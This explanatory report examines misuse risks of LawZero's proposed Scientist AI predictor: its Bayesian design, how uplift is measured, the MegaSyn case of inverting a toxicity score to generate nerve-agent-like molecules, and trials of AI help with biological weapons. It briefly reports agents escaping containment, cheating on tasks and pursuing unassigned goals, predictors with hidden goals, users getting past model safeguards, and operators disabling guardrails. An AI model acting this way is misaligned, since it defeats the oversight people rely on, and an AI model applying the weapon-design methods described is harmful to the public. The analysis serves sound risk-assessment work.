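# Misuse and Weaponization Risks of Powerful Non-Agentic Scientific Predictors

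## What a non-agentic scientific predictor is and what its safety case leaves out

A non-agentic scientific predictor is an AI system that only answers questions about the world with probabilities. Someone gives it a context and a statement, such as a patient's medical record and the claim that a certain drug will help her, and it returns a number between 0 and 1. It has no goals of its own and chooses no actions, unlike an agent, which observes its surroundings and acts to pursue a goal over time. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, such as programs that write and run code on someone's behalf.

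The best-known plan for a predictor is the Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. His main worry is misalignment, which means AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. A system with no goals should have no reason to do these things.

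Even if a predictor has no goals, the people using it do, and some of those goals are bad. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the design at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and say that it would need further measures against misuse.

### How the Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect to explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions.

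Bayes' rule sets the weight of each theory: its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data actually observed. The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The weights that result, once scaled to add up to 1, are the posterior, the probabilities that a prior belief and the evidence together imply. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

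P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | x, D) · P(y | x, T)

Here y is the statement in question, x the context, D the data, and the sum runs over all theories T.

Suppose a chemical has leaked into a reservoir, and a water company engineer asks how likely it is that people who drink the treated water will fall ill. On one theory, the treatment plant breaks the chemical down and the chance of illness is 0.1. On another, the chemical passes through and the chance is 0.9. If the evidence gives the first theory a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. A system that used only the likelier theory would return 0.1, and the engineer might keep supplying the water. Averaging protects against this overconfidence, and Bengio and colleagues count that protection among the main safety advantages of the approach. Nobody can enumerate every theory, so a neural network has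 to approximate the average.

A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), renames some components and adds detail. It calls the central network the Predictor. The Predictor can answer at once or average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. For a mathematical conjecture, such a statement might be a sketch of a proof. The Explainer need not be trustworthy. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, that misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator do little damage as long as a neutral estimator judges them.

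Two training requirements are supposed to keep the Predictor neutral. The first is that most text in the training set is recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates constantly upward, the record includes only the fact that the website stated this, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether it is true. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what people write without imitating them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The second requirement is that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, which is called consequence-invariance in the 2026 paper.

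A scaffold of ordinary code sends questions to the Predictor and determines how its answers are used. Part of the scaffold is a guardrail, which withholds an answer or blocks an action when the Predictor's estimate of the resulting harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that also receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Goals can therefore still enter the system, through code that people write and can inspect.

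LawZero has three uses in mind:

- **A research tool.** The system weighs competing theories and suggests the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People carry out the experiments, the results go into the data, and the cycle starts again.
- **A guardrail for agents.** When some other AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the scaffold blocks it above a set threshold.
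- **An aid to building safer AI.** Researchers could ask whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, and how to build one. An untrusted agent might answer with code that contains a hidden back door. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no motive to.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

The argument that this design is safe depends on an explanation of what makes an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three components, and a system can have more or less of each.

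Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one of sorts if its designer penalizes errors on one class twice as heavily. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

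"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose a danger of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would deal with most of that risk. The Scientist AI it proposes restricts both goal-directedness and affordances, for redundancy. Its training is meant to eliminate goal-directedness, and it can only output probabilities. In theory, each question has only one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

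The predictor keeps its intelligence, and LawZero wants it to have as much as possible. The person who asks it a question already has goals and the means to act on them, such as hands, money and perhaps a laboratory. If that person lacked intelligence, the predictor supplies it, and together they have all three components. The argument that the predictor is safe because it lacks some of these components therefore applies only to the machine on its own.

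### What exists so far

LawZero says on its research page that it is still building towards the Scientist AI, and the published design has large gaps. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting raw text into attributed records but gives no finished algorithm. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. As a stopgap, it proposes fine-tuning an existing language model to serve as a guardrail. The full version would be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their drives.

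Some existing systems partly resemble a non-agentic scientific predictor. Bengio and colleagues give protein-structure prediction as the best-known example of scientific progress without an agent. Such a program takes a protein's sequence and returns its likely shape. It needs no goal, but it answers only one kind of question and offers no causal theory that a biologist could read and dispute. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training is also a partial match. It predicts text in general and pursues no goal, but it predicts what people would write, which may be false. With a goal in its prompt and some code to carry out its replies, such a model can already serve as the core of an agent, which sets a precedent for scientific predictors.

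### Hidden goals, honest mistakes and misuse

The engineer's question about the reservoir can lead to harm in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

In the first case, training has gone wrong and the Predictor has acquired a hidden goal that would be advanced if townspeople got sick. The evidence supports a probability of 0.9, but the Predictor returns 0.02. One false number would rarely be enough, because the engineer will ask follow-up questions and someone will test the water. The Predictor would have to understate the danger repeatedly, in answers that are consistent with each other. This is misalignment, the 2026 safety case's subject. In it, Bengio and colleagues mainly argue that predictors with such a coordinated pattern of errors are extremely rare, and that nothing in a training process that ignores consequences would steer it toward them.

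Now suppose the Predictor has no hidden goal, but every study of the chemical tested healthy adults, and infants are far more sensitive, so the posterior itself is 0.02. The Predictor reports it accurately, the engineer leaves the taps on, and children fall ill. Better data would have helped, but more computing power would not, since it only brings the answer closer to the posterior. The 2026 paper defines danger relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects every hazard.

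In the last case, the true risk is high and the Predictor correctly returns 0.9. The engineer shuts the intake, but a poisoner who asks the same question about the same chemical and concentration learns that his plan will probably work.

Greater accuracy reduces the harm in the first two cases, but in the third it gives the poisoner better information. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, presents as a central result that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off between them. That may well be right about hidden goals, but it does not apply to misuse, where a less accurate predictor would sometimes be safer.

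Misuse and misalignment can overlap. According to the 2026 paper, misalignment may play a part when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a current model despite its safety training. The model has then helped a criminal when its designers intended it to refuse. The poisoner could misuse the Predictor without any such failure.

### What Bengio and his co-authors concede

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent, "maybe for military or economic purposes", and that humans could lose control as a result. A user would ask the system what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. Their example of a goal is building a dangerous new weapon.

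*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes two ways a non-agentic predictor could lead to harm. A person could use its answers directly, to design bioweapons, improve explosives, tailor propaganda to an election or work out how best to suppress an opposition. Or a person could convert the predictor into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The paper proposes a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail against both, but adds that technical solutions alone cannot mitigate any of these risks. It calls for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties, and does not expect those to be enough either. Near the end, it gives one reason why humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself, which is that hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a rogue agent.

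The 2026 paper draws its boundary more formally. The safety argument covers harm that arises from the Predictor's own implicit goals. Bengio and colleagues put outside its scope:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power;
- misuse by people who intentionally deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways;
- the safety of agentic scaffolds that someone builds on top of the Predictor;
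- adversarial questions meant to trick the system;
- a prior or a dataset that someone has engineered so that even the honest posterior steers towards harm.

LawZero repeated the first three exclusions in its announcement and added that its current research is heading towards agentic extensions, which the proof does not cover.

Fornasiere and colleagues agree that the system could be misused and that someone will have to restrict and regulate access, but they are more hopeful about ordinary users and think a safe public interface is feasible. They suggest it might be enough to let users ask only about facts and to bar questions about how people or other agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. The reservoir question is allowed under both limits because it is factual and mentions no agent. The additional filter they describe would therefore have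 to stop the poisoner. This filter is another instance of the Scientist AI that estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm.

### Users and operators

The 2025 paper speaks of "a user" in both of its misuse routes. That word covers two people in very different positions.

A user such as the poisoner sends questions through an interface that someone else controls and sees only what the scaffold releases. The guardrail can block his questions, and the people who run the service can record them or close his account. He can still build a crude agent by writing a program that sends thousands of questions and acts on the answers, but each question has to pass the guardrail.

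Whoever runs the predictor also controls the scaffold, including the guardrail. In the 2026 design, people specify which event counts as harm and set the threshold above which the system withholds an answer. A malicious operator can leave his own purposes out of that definition, raise the threshold until nothing triggers it, or delete the guardrail's code. The Predictor would still return the same honest probabilities. If he also controls training, he can tamper with the prior or the data, the last exclusion on the list above. The military and economic motives that Bengio and colleagues mention in 2025 suggest misuse by states and companies, the parties most likely to run such a system themselves.

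A user can also become an operator by obtaining a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model behind any scaffold or none, so someone who steals the weights or downloads them after an open release no longer has to get past anyone else's interface.

The 2025 paper names three kinds of protection against misuse: guardrails built from the Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. All three can work against a user, and security can keep an outsider from becoming an operator. But an operator who already holds the system legitimately can switch off the guardrail, and the security protects his access, so the only remaining protection is the law and whoever can enforce it.

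## How causal theories and stated uncertainty could help a weapon builder

The number a poisoner gets when he asks about the reservoir may or may not make him more dangerous. It saves him only a few minutes if any toxicology handbook gives the same answer, but it helps him a great deal if he would otherwise have guessed wrong and failed. Uplift is the increase in someone's chance of success, or in their speed, compared with the other tools they could have used.

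### Measuring uplift

Written as a difference, it is

uplift = P(success | person, other tools and the predictor) − P(success | person, other tools)

A figure for uplift must therefore specify a person, a task and a baseline. Some researchers divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does for cyberattacks. Usage also varies between organisations. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for changes in a model's own performance between versions.

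The choice of baseline matters most when measuring uplift. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares a model with the tools available in 2021 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Another company framework, examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift" beyond public research and tools but does not define how much is material. Suppose someone's chance of success is 3% with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's public tools and 25% with a new predictor. The predictor's uplift is 22 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over today's. If companies compare each release only with what is already public, many small uplifts can add up to a large one without any single release looking serious.

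Uplift depends on how much a prediction improves on what the user could do without it, not on accuracy alone. A perfectly accurate boiling point for water provides no uplift because anyone can look it up, while a rough estimate may help a lot if the alternative is guessing. Uplift is also possible when every fact involved is already public. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which ASIS International quotes, warns that AI systems can lower expertise barriers by "combining and interpreting existing complex information on the Internet" and tailoring advice to a particular plan.

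Uplift differs from an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard depends on the information and where it could spread, whereas uplift depends on what a particular person could do without the tool. Dangerous instructions that are already widely available online are still hazardous, but a predictor that repeats them provides almost no uplift. Conversely, "The second valve is probably faulty" is harmless to publish but provides uplift to a weapon builder if it describes their valve.

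### What a causal theory adds to a list of facts

A pump at the engineer's treatment plant keeps shutting down, usually on hot days. She can forecast the next shutdown from her records of dates and temperatures, but they don't show what to change. One theory is that the motor overheats, and another is that the pump is overloaded because people use more water in hot weather. Both fit the records, but they differ on what would happen if she installed a fan to cool the motor, which nobody has tried. The first predicts that most of the shutdowns would stop, and the second that nothing would change.

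Bengio and colleagues build their 2026 design on theories that can answer such questions, called structural causal models. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. To predict the effect of changing a variable, one fixes it at its new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. This distinguishes the effect of setting a variable to a value from what is usually observed when it has that value. If overload is the real cause of the shutdowns, the records will still show few of them when the motor is cool, because the motor is cool on cool days, when people use less water. But cooling the motor on a hot day would not prevent a shutdown.

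Written instructions may not cover a weapon builder's situation if he has a different room, a substitute part or older equipment. A predictor with a causal theory can still estimate the probability that the altered procedure will work, so he need not try every variation himself. Bengio and colleagues consider it a safety requirement that humans understand the Scientist AI's reasons, so they want people to be able to question any part of its justification in more and more detail. A malicious user would be able to question it in the same way and learn from the answers.

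### Choosing the next test and knowing when to stop

If the engineer's two theories are equally likely, an honest predictor will put the chance that a fan solves the problem at about 0.5. That gives her little help in deciding whether to buy a fan, but she can see from it that a test would be worthwhile. The number is useful because the predictor is calibrated, meaning that about half of the claims it rates at 50% turn out to be true, about 80% of those it rates at 80%, and so on.

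The 2025 paper's method for choosing experiments relies on these probabilities. It favours those with high information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that an experiment should remove. For an experiment e, this is

information gain(e) = average of log₂ [ P(outcome | theory, e) / P(outcome | e) ]

with the average taken over theories, weighted by the posterior, and over the outcomes that each theory predicts. Say the overheating theory gives a 90% chance that a borrowed fan will stop the shutdowns, and the overload theory gives 10%. The trial then yields 0.53 bits, about half of the one bit that would settle the matter. Recording another shutdown on a hot day yields nothing, since both theories predict it equally well.

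Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network that suggests good ones:

1. The system draws a candidate experiment.
2. It draws a theory from the posterior.
3. It draws an outcome that this theory predicts for the experiment.

A second network learns to estimate information gain, using the logarithm in the formula as its training target, and its estimates train the first network to suggest informative experiments more often. All of this happens in simulation. The paper adds a guardrail to remove dangerous or unethical experiments, which is necessary because the formula measures only how much an experiment would teach, whether about a vaccine or a weapon.

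The saving can be large even in simple repairs. Suppose the pump will not start and exactly one of eight possible causes is responsible. Each takes a day to check. If the engineer checks them in random order, she finds the cause after 4.5 tests on average. Now suppose a predictor gives one cause a 70% probability and splits the other 30% evenly among the remaining seven. If she checks the most likely cause first, she finishes after one test 70% of the time and otherwise needs five on average, including the first. Her new average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 tests.

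This works only if the 70% is accurate. If the favourite were the cause only one time in eight, the average would go back to 4.5, and she might already have bought the wrong spare part.

She can also use the stated uncertainty to decide when to stop. If the predictor gives the repaired pump a 97% chance of lasting the summer, more tests are a waste of time. If it gives 5%, she should buy a new pump.

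A weapon builder makes the same decisions under more pressure, because each test uses up materials and risks detection. A calibrated estimate that his whole plan had a 2% chance of working could discourage him, but he could also use it to find a better plan. Today's chatbots sometimes hinder him by accident, and a calibrated predictor would remove that obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that misleading answers can make users more confident while sending them into dead ends, which may be a deterrent in practice.

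### Ten steps and one bottleneck

Most large projects need many steps to go right. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole project has about a 3% chance of success (0.7^10). Modest help that raises each step to 90% would raise that chance to about 35%, roughly twelve times as high.

By the same calculation, if one step stays at a 5% chance of success, the whole project has at most a 5% chance, even if the other nine steps never fail. That step might be obtaining a controlled material or doing work that takes years of hands-on practice. A predictor can't supply the material or the practised skill, because it returns only probabilities and explanations.

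| Project | Chance before | Chance after | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each raised from 70% to 90% | 2.8% | 34.9% | 12 times | 32 points |
| Nine steps raised from 70% to 90%, one stays at 5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 10 times | 1.7 points |
| Ten steps, each raised from 90% to 95% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 1.7 times | 25 points |

The bottleneck barely changes the ratio, but it shrinks the difference from 32 percentage points to less than 2. A headline such as "AI makes attackers ten times as likely to succeed" could therefore describe either of the first two projects, although the difference matters more for expected harm.

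Anterola and colleagues use the same multiplication to model misuse, and give two reasons not to rely on a bottleneck for long. First, some steps have several routes. If a builder can try three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, at least one works about 14% of the time, so assigning the step a 5% chance understates the risk. The builder could also use a predictor to choose which route to try first. Second, laboratory robots and other automation may turn manual work into something closer to an information problem, which AI can help with. They accept that physical barriers hold back attackers now, but treat this as a temporary assumption that someone has to keep checking.

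### From predicting a property to designing for it

So far the builder has asked about plans he already had. He can also use a predictor to come up with new ones.

Suppose a manufacturer has a predictor that takes a recipe for glue and returns the probability that the glue will hold under water. A short program proposes a recipe, gets its probability from the predictor, changes one ingredient and keeps the change if the probability goes up. After thousands of rounds it has a recipe with a very high probability. Together, the predictor and the program design glue, even though the predictor only returns probabilities and the goal is in the line of code that keeps the better recipe.

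A predictor has to be very accurate for this to work well. Suppose 100 out of a million glue recipes hold under water. If the predictor recognises all 100 but also wrongly approves 1% of the rest, it will approve about 10,100, and the laboratory will have to make roughly 100 glues for each one that works. If it wrongly approves only 0.01%, about half of the approved recipes are good, and the laboratory will have to make about two. Errors matter even more when a search keeps changing recipes to raise their scores, because it finds recipes the predictor overrates as well as good ones. The Scientist AI should be better for design because it averages over theories, so an odd recipe on which the theories disagree would get only a middling score.

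A drug company showed how easily someone can use such a search to find harmful molecules. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for treatments for rare diseases, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference about how people might misuse its software. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to try misusing it themselves, and published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The company's program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them with models that predict their biological effects. Normally, activity against a disease raises the score and toxicity lowers it. The team made toxicity raise the score instead, and steered the search towards a known class of nerve agents.

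In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included several known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which were predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The team used open data and, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 Mac. The company had built its toxicity models to protect patients, and had previously used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same biological target.

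The known weapons in the output are the best evidence that the scores were informative, because the team had not entered the exact structure of the agent it used as a guide. But it had aimed the search at that class, so finding members of the class is weaker evidence about the unfamiliar molecules. Ekins and Urbina did not narrow down the list or make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. If the program's error rate was like that of the first glue predictor, most could be false alarms. The study demonstrated a method but did not measure uplift, because it did not test whether a malicious person could produce or use any of the molecules, or compare the program with a chemist working without it.

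The journal's editor and reviewers still treated the method as an information hazard. Ekins recalls that they cut details even after the team had censored itself.

MegaSyn scored only a few properties. A general scientific predictor could also estimate whether someone could make a molecule and whether it would stay stable, two of the questions the 2022 study left unanswered.

### Whether theory is what weapon builders lack

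Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. On this view, weapon builders mostly have enough theory but are short of materials, organisation and skill. Better predictions would improve the steps that were already going well, but not the 5% step.

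*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from uplift in laboratory work. It describes a large gap between designing a biological threat with AI and carrying out the design, especially for people without relevant expertise. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that practical barriers leave substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk.

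Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so easily could accelerate weapons development even if the practical work remains hard. A predictor can also help with the practical work. Much of that work consists of finding out why something failed, and a predictor can provide the part of an experienced technician's skill that lies in knowing which of several possible causes to suspect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* argues that language models may already be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. However, its participants worked on computer tasks, and laboratory trials are a better test of manual skill.

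A predictor's help with diagnosis also depends on what its user can report. The engineer can say that the motor hums but does not turn, which rules out several causes. A novice may not notice the hum, and if he can say only that the pump is broken, the predictor may have to leave the probability of each cause near one in eight. Even a correct diagnosis does not give the user the skill to make the repair, such as redoing a failed weld.

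The objection is therefore strongest for people who work alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while expertise and physical execution still limit them. Organised groups can make more use of the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States already have high capability and may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. The third project in the table follows this pattern, with a relative gain of only 1.7 times but an absolute gain of 25 points. A group with skilled staff, materials and a laboratory may have no 5% step left, and theory could then be what it lacks.

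## What studies have measured about AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can yet measure how much a Scientist AI would help a weapon builder, because LawZero has not finished building one. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and of narrower models that biologists use to predict or design proteins and genomes. Most of it concerns biology rather than chemistry.

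Unlike a Scientist AI, language models write out whole procedures, which helps someone who doesn't know where to start. They also tend to give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, which a calibrated predictor should not do. A result for a language model could therefore overstate or understate how much a predictor would help, depending on the user.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial was held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind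 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

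The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, so it was likely to find no significant difference even if the models were quite useful.

Other measures suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose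 that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the estimate makes a fivefold effect on novices look very unlikely for the models of that summer.

The models did worst at DNA assembly, where participants had to choose exact sequences and matching materials, and the models often suggested wrong ones. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. A calibrated predictor might have helped more here, because participants could have asked how likely each selection was to work before ordering it. It would have helped less with keeping cells free of contamination, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

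A smaller pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees a simpler task with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. For the second attempt, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports one additional success in the control group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The team's observations were more useful than the success counts. For example, an early version of the chatbot repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

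The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also run laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in these studies. That result is not evidence of uplift without a comparison to novices who had no AI. In the Cambridge trial, more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that the trial's designers had expected beginners to find difficult.

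### Plans and protocols on paper

The measured effects are larger for tasks that only involve writing. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute checked some protocols in a laboratory to validate its scoring, but this doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried them out.

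Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the chance by less than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a chance of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. Transformer's article misreported the result as "almost five times more likely".

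*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also presents a ratio of odds as a ratio of accuracy in its headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is between three and four times as high and still a large effect. The study had 57 participants, who spent up to 13 hours on a task, but its multiple-choice results are based on only ten people without a scientific background, each of whom answered many questions. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

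AI did not help on one of the study's tasks, a virology design problem, where the group without it scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). All participants had received the scientific paper that the solution depended on. The researchers suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where the models would have been most useful. If so, part of the uplift measured on written tasks comes from finding the right source quickly, and a system that only judges claims would provide less of that help.

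Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a bioweapons planning trial by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

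Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes a trial in which Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet.

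A single critical failure is enough to stop a protocol from working, so none of these would have worked as written, and even the best had two. Someone able to spot and fix those two mistakes would still have gained a lot, which is one reason to expect the same draft to help an expert more than a novice. The groups were small. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, perhaps by chance or because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

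A companion trial asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no comparison group working without the model, so the trial does not measure how much the model improved the plans.

In September 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on experts' ratings to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. The scale ran from 0 (no better than textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The chemists' ratings are too few and too varied to show much about uplift for chemical weapons.

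Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Its reasons included the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Reviewers found that some of the model's quantities were off by a factor of ten or more and that others were guesses. The model's initial plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when someone challenged them, so users who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors.

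LawZero wants to improve calibration, so the trials with biologists may understate how much a Scientist AI could help someone who can ask precise questions.

### Tests of expert knowledge

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators also give models exams. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment went wrong. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

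Human experts average only 22% on the test, partly because an answer counts only if it selects all the correct statements from a list and no others. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one independently, a score of 22% corresponds to being right about 74% of the time on each statement, and 58% corresponds to about 90%. The experts answered questions in their own specialties and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could look things up but could not ask colleagues or use a language model.

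In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who had taken the same test. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a similar result for GPT-5.5's successor.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
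| Expert virologists | 22% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Novices with the internet and 2025 models | 28% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

Small differences in the table mean little. Evaluators use different versions of the test, and some use only the questions that have no images, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. Anthropic's scores for a single model changed by up to four points when it updated its testing software.

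GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. On UK AISI's open-ended questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models did up to 60% better than the biologists, and their performance in chemistry was catching up.

The virology test comes close to what a Scientist AI would do, since each question amounts to a set of claims to judge true or false. But it doesn't reward calibration. A model that assigns a statement a 55% probability gets the same credit as one that assigns it 99%, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend a month on an experiment.

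### Why high scores did not carry over to the bench

The novices in Cambridge could use o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's co-authors, describes the trial as a direct test of whether models with such scores help novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

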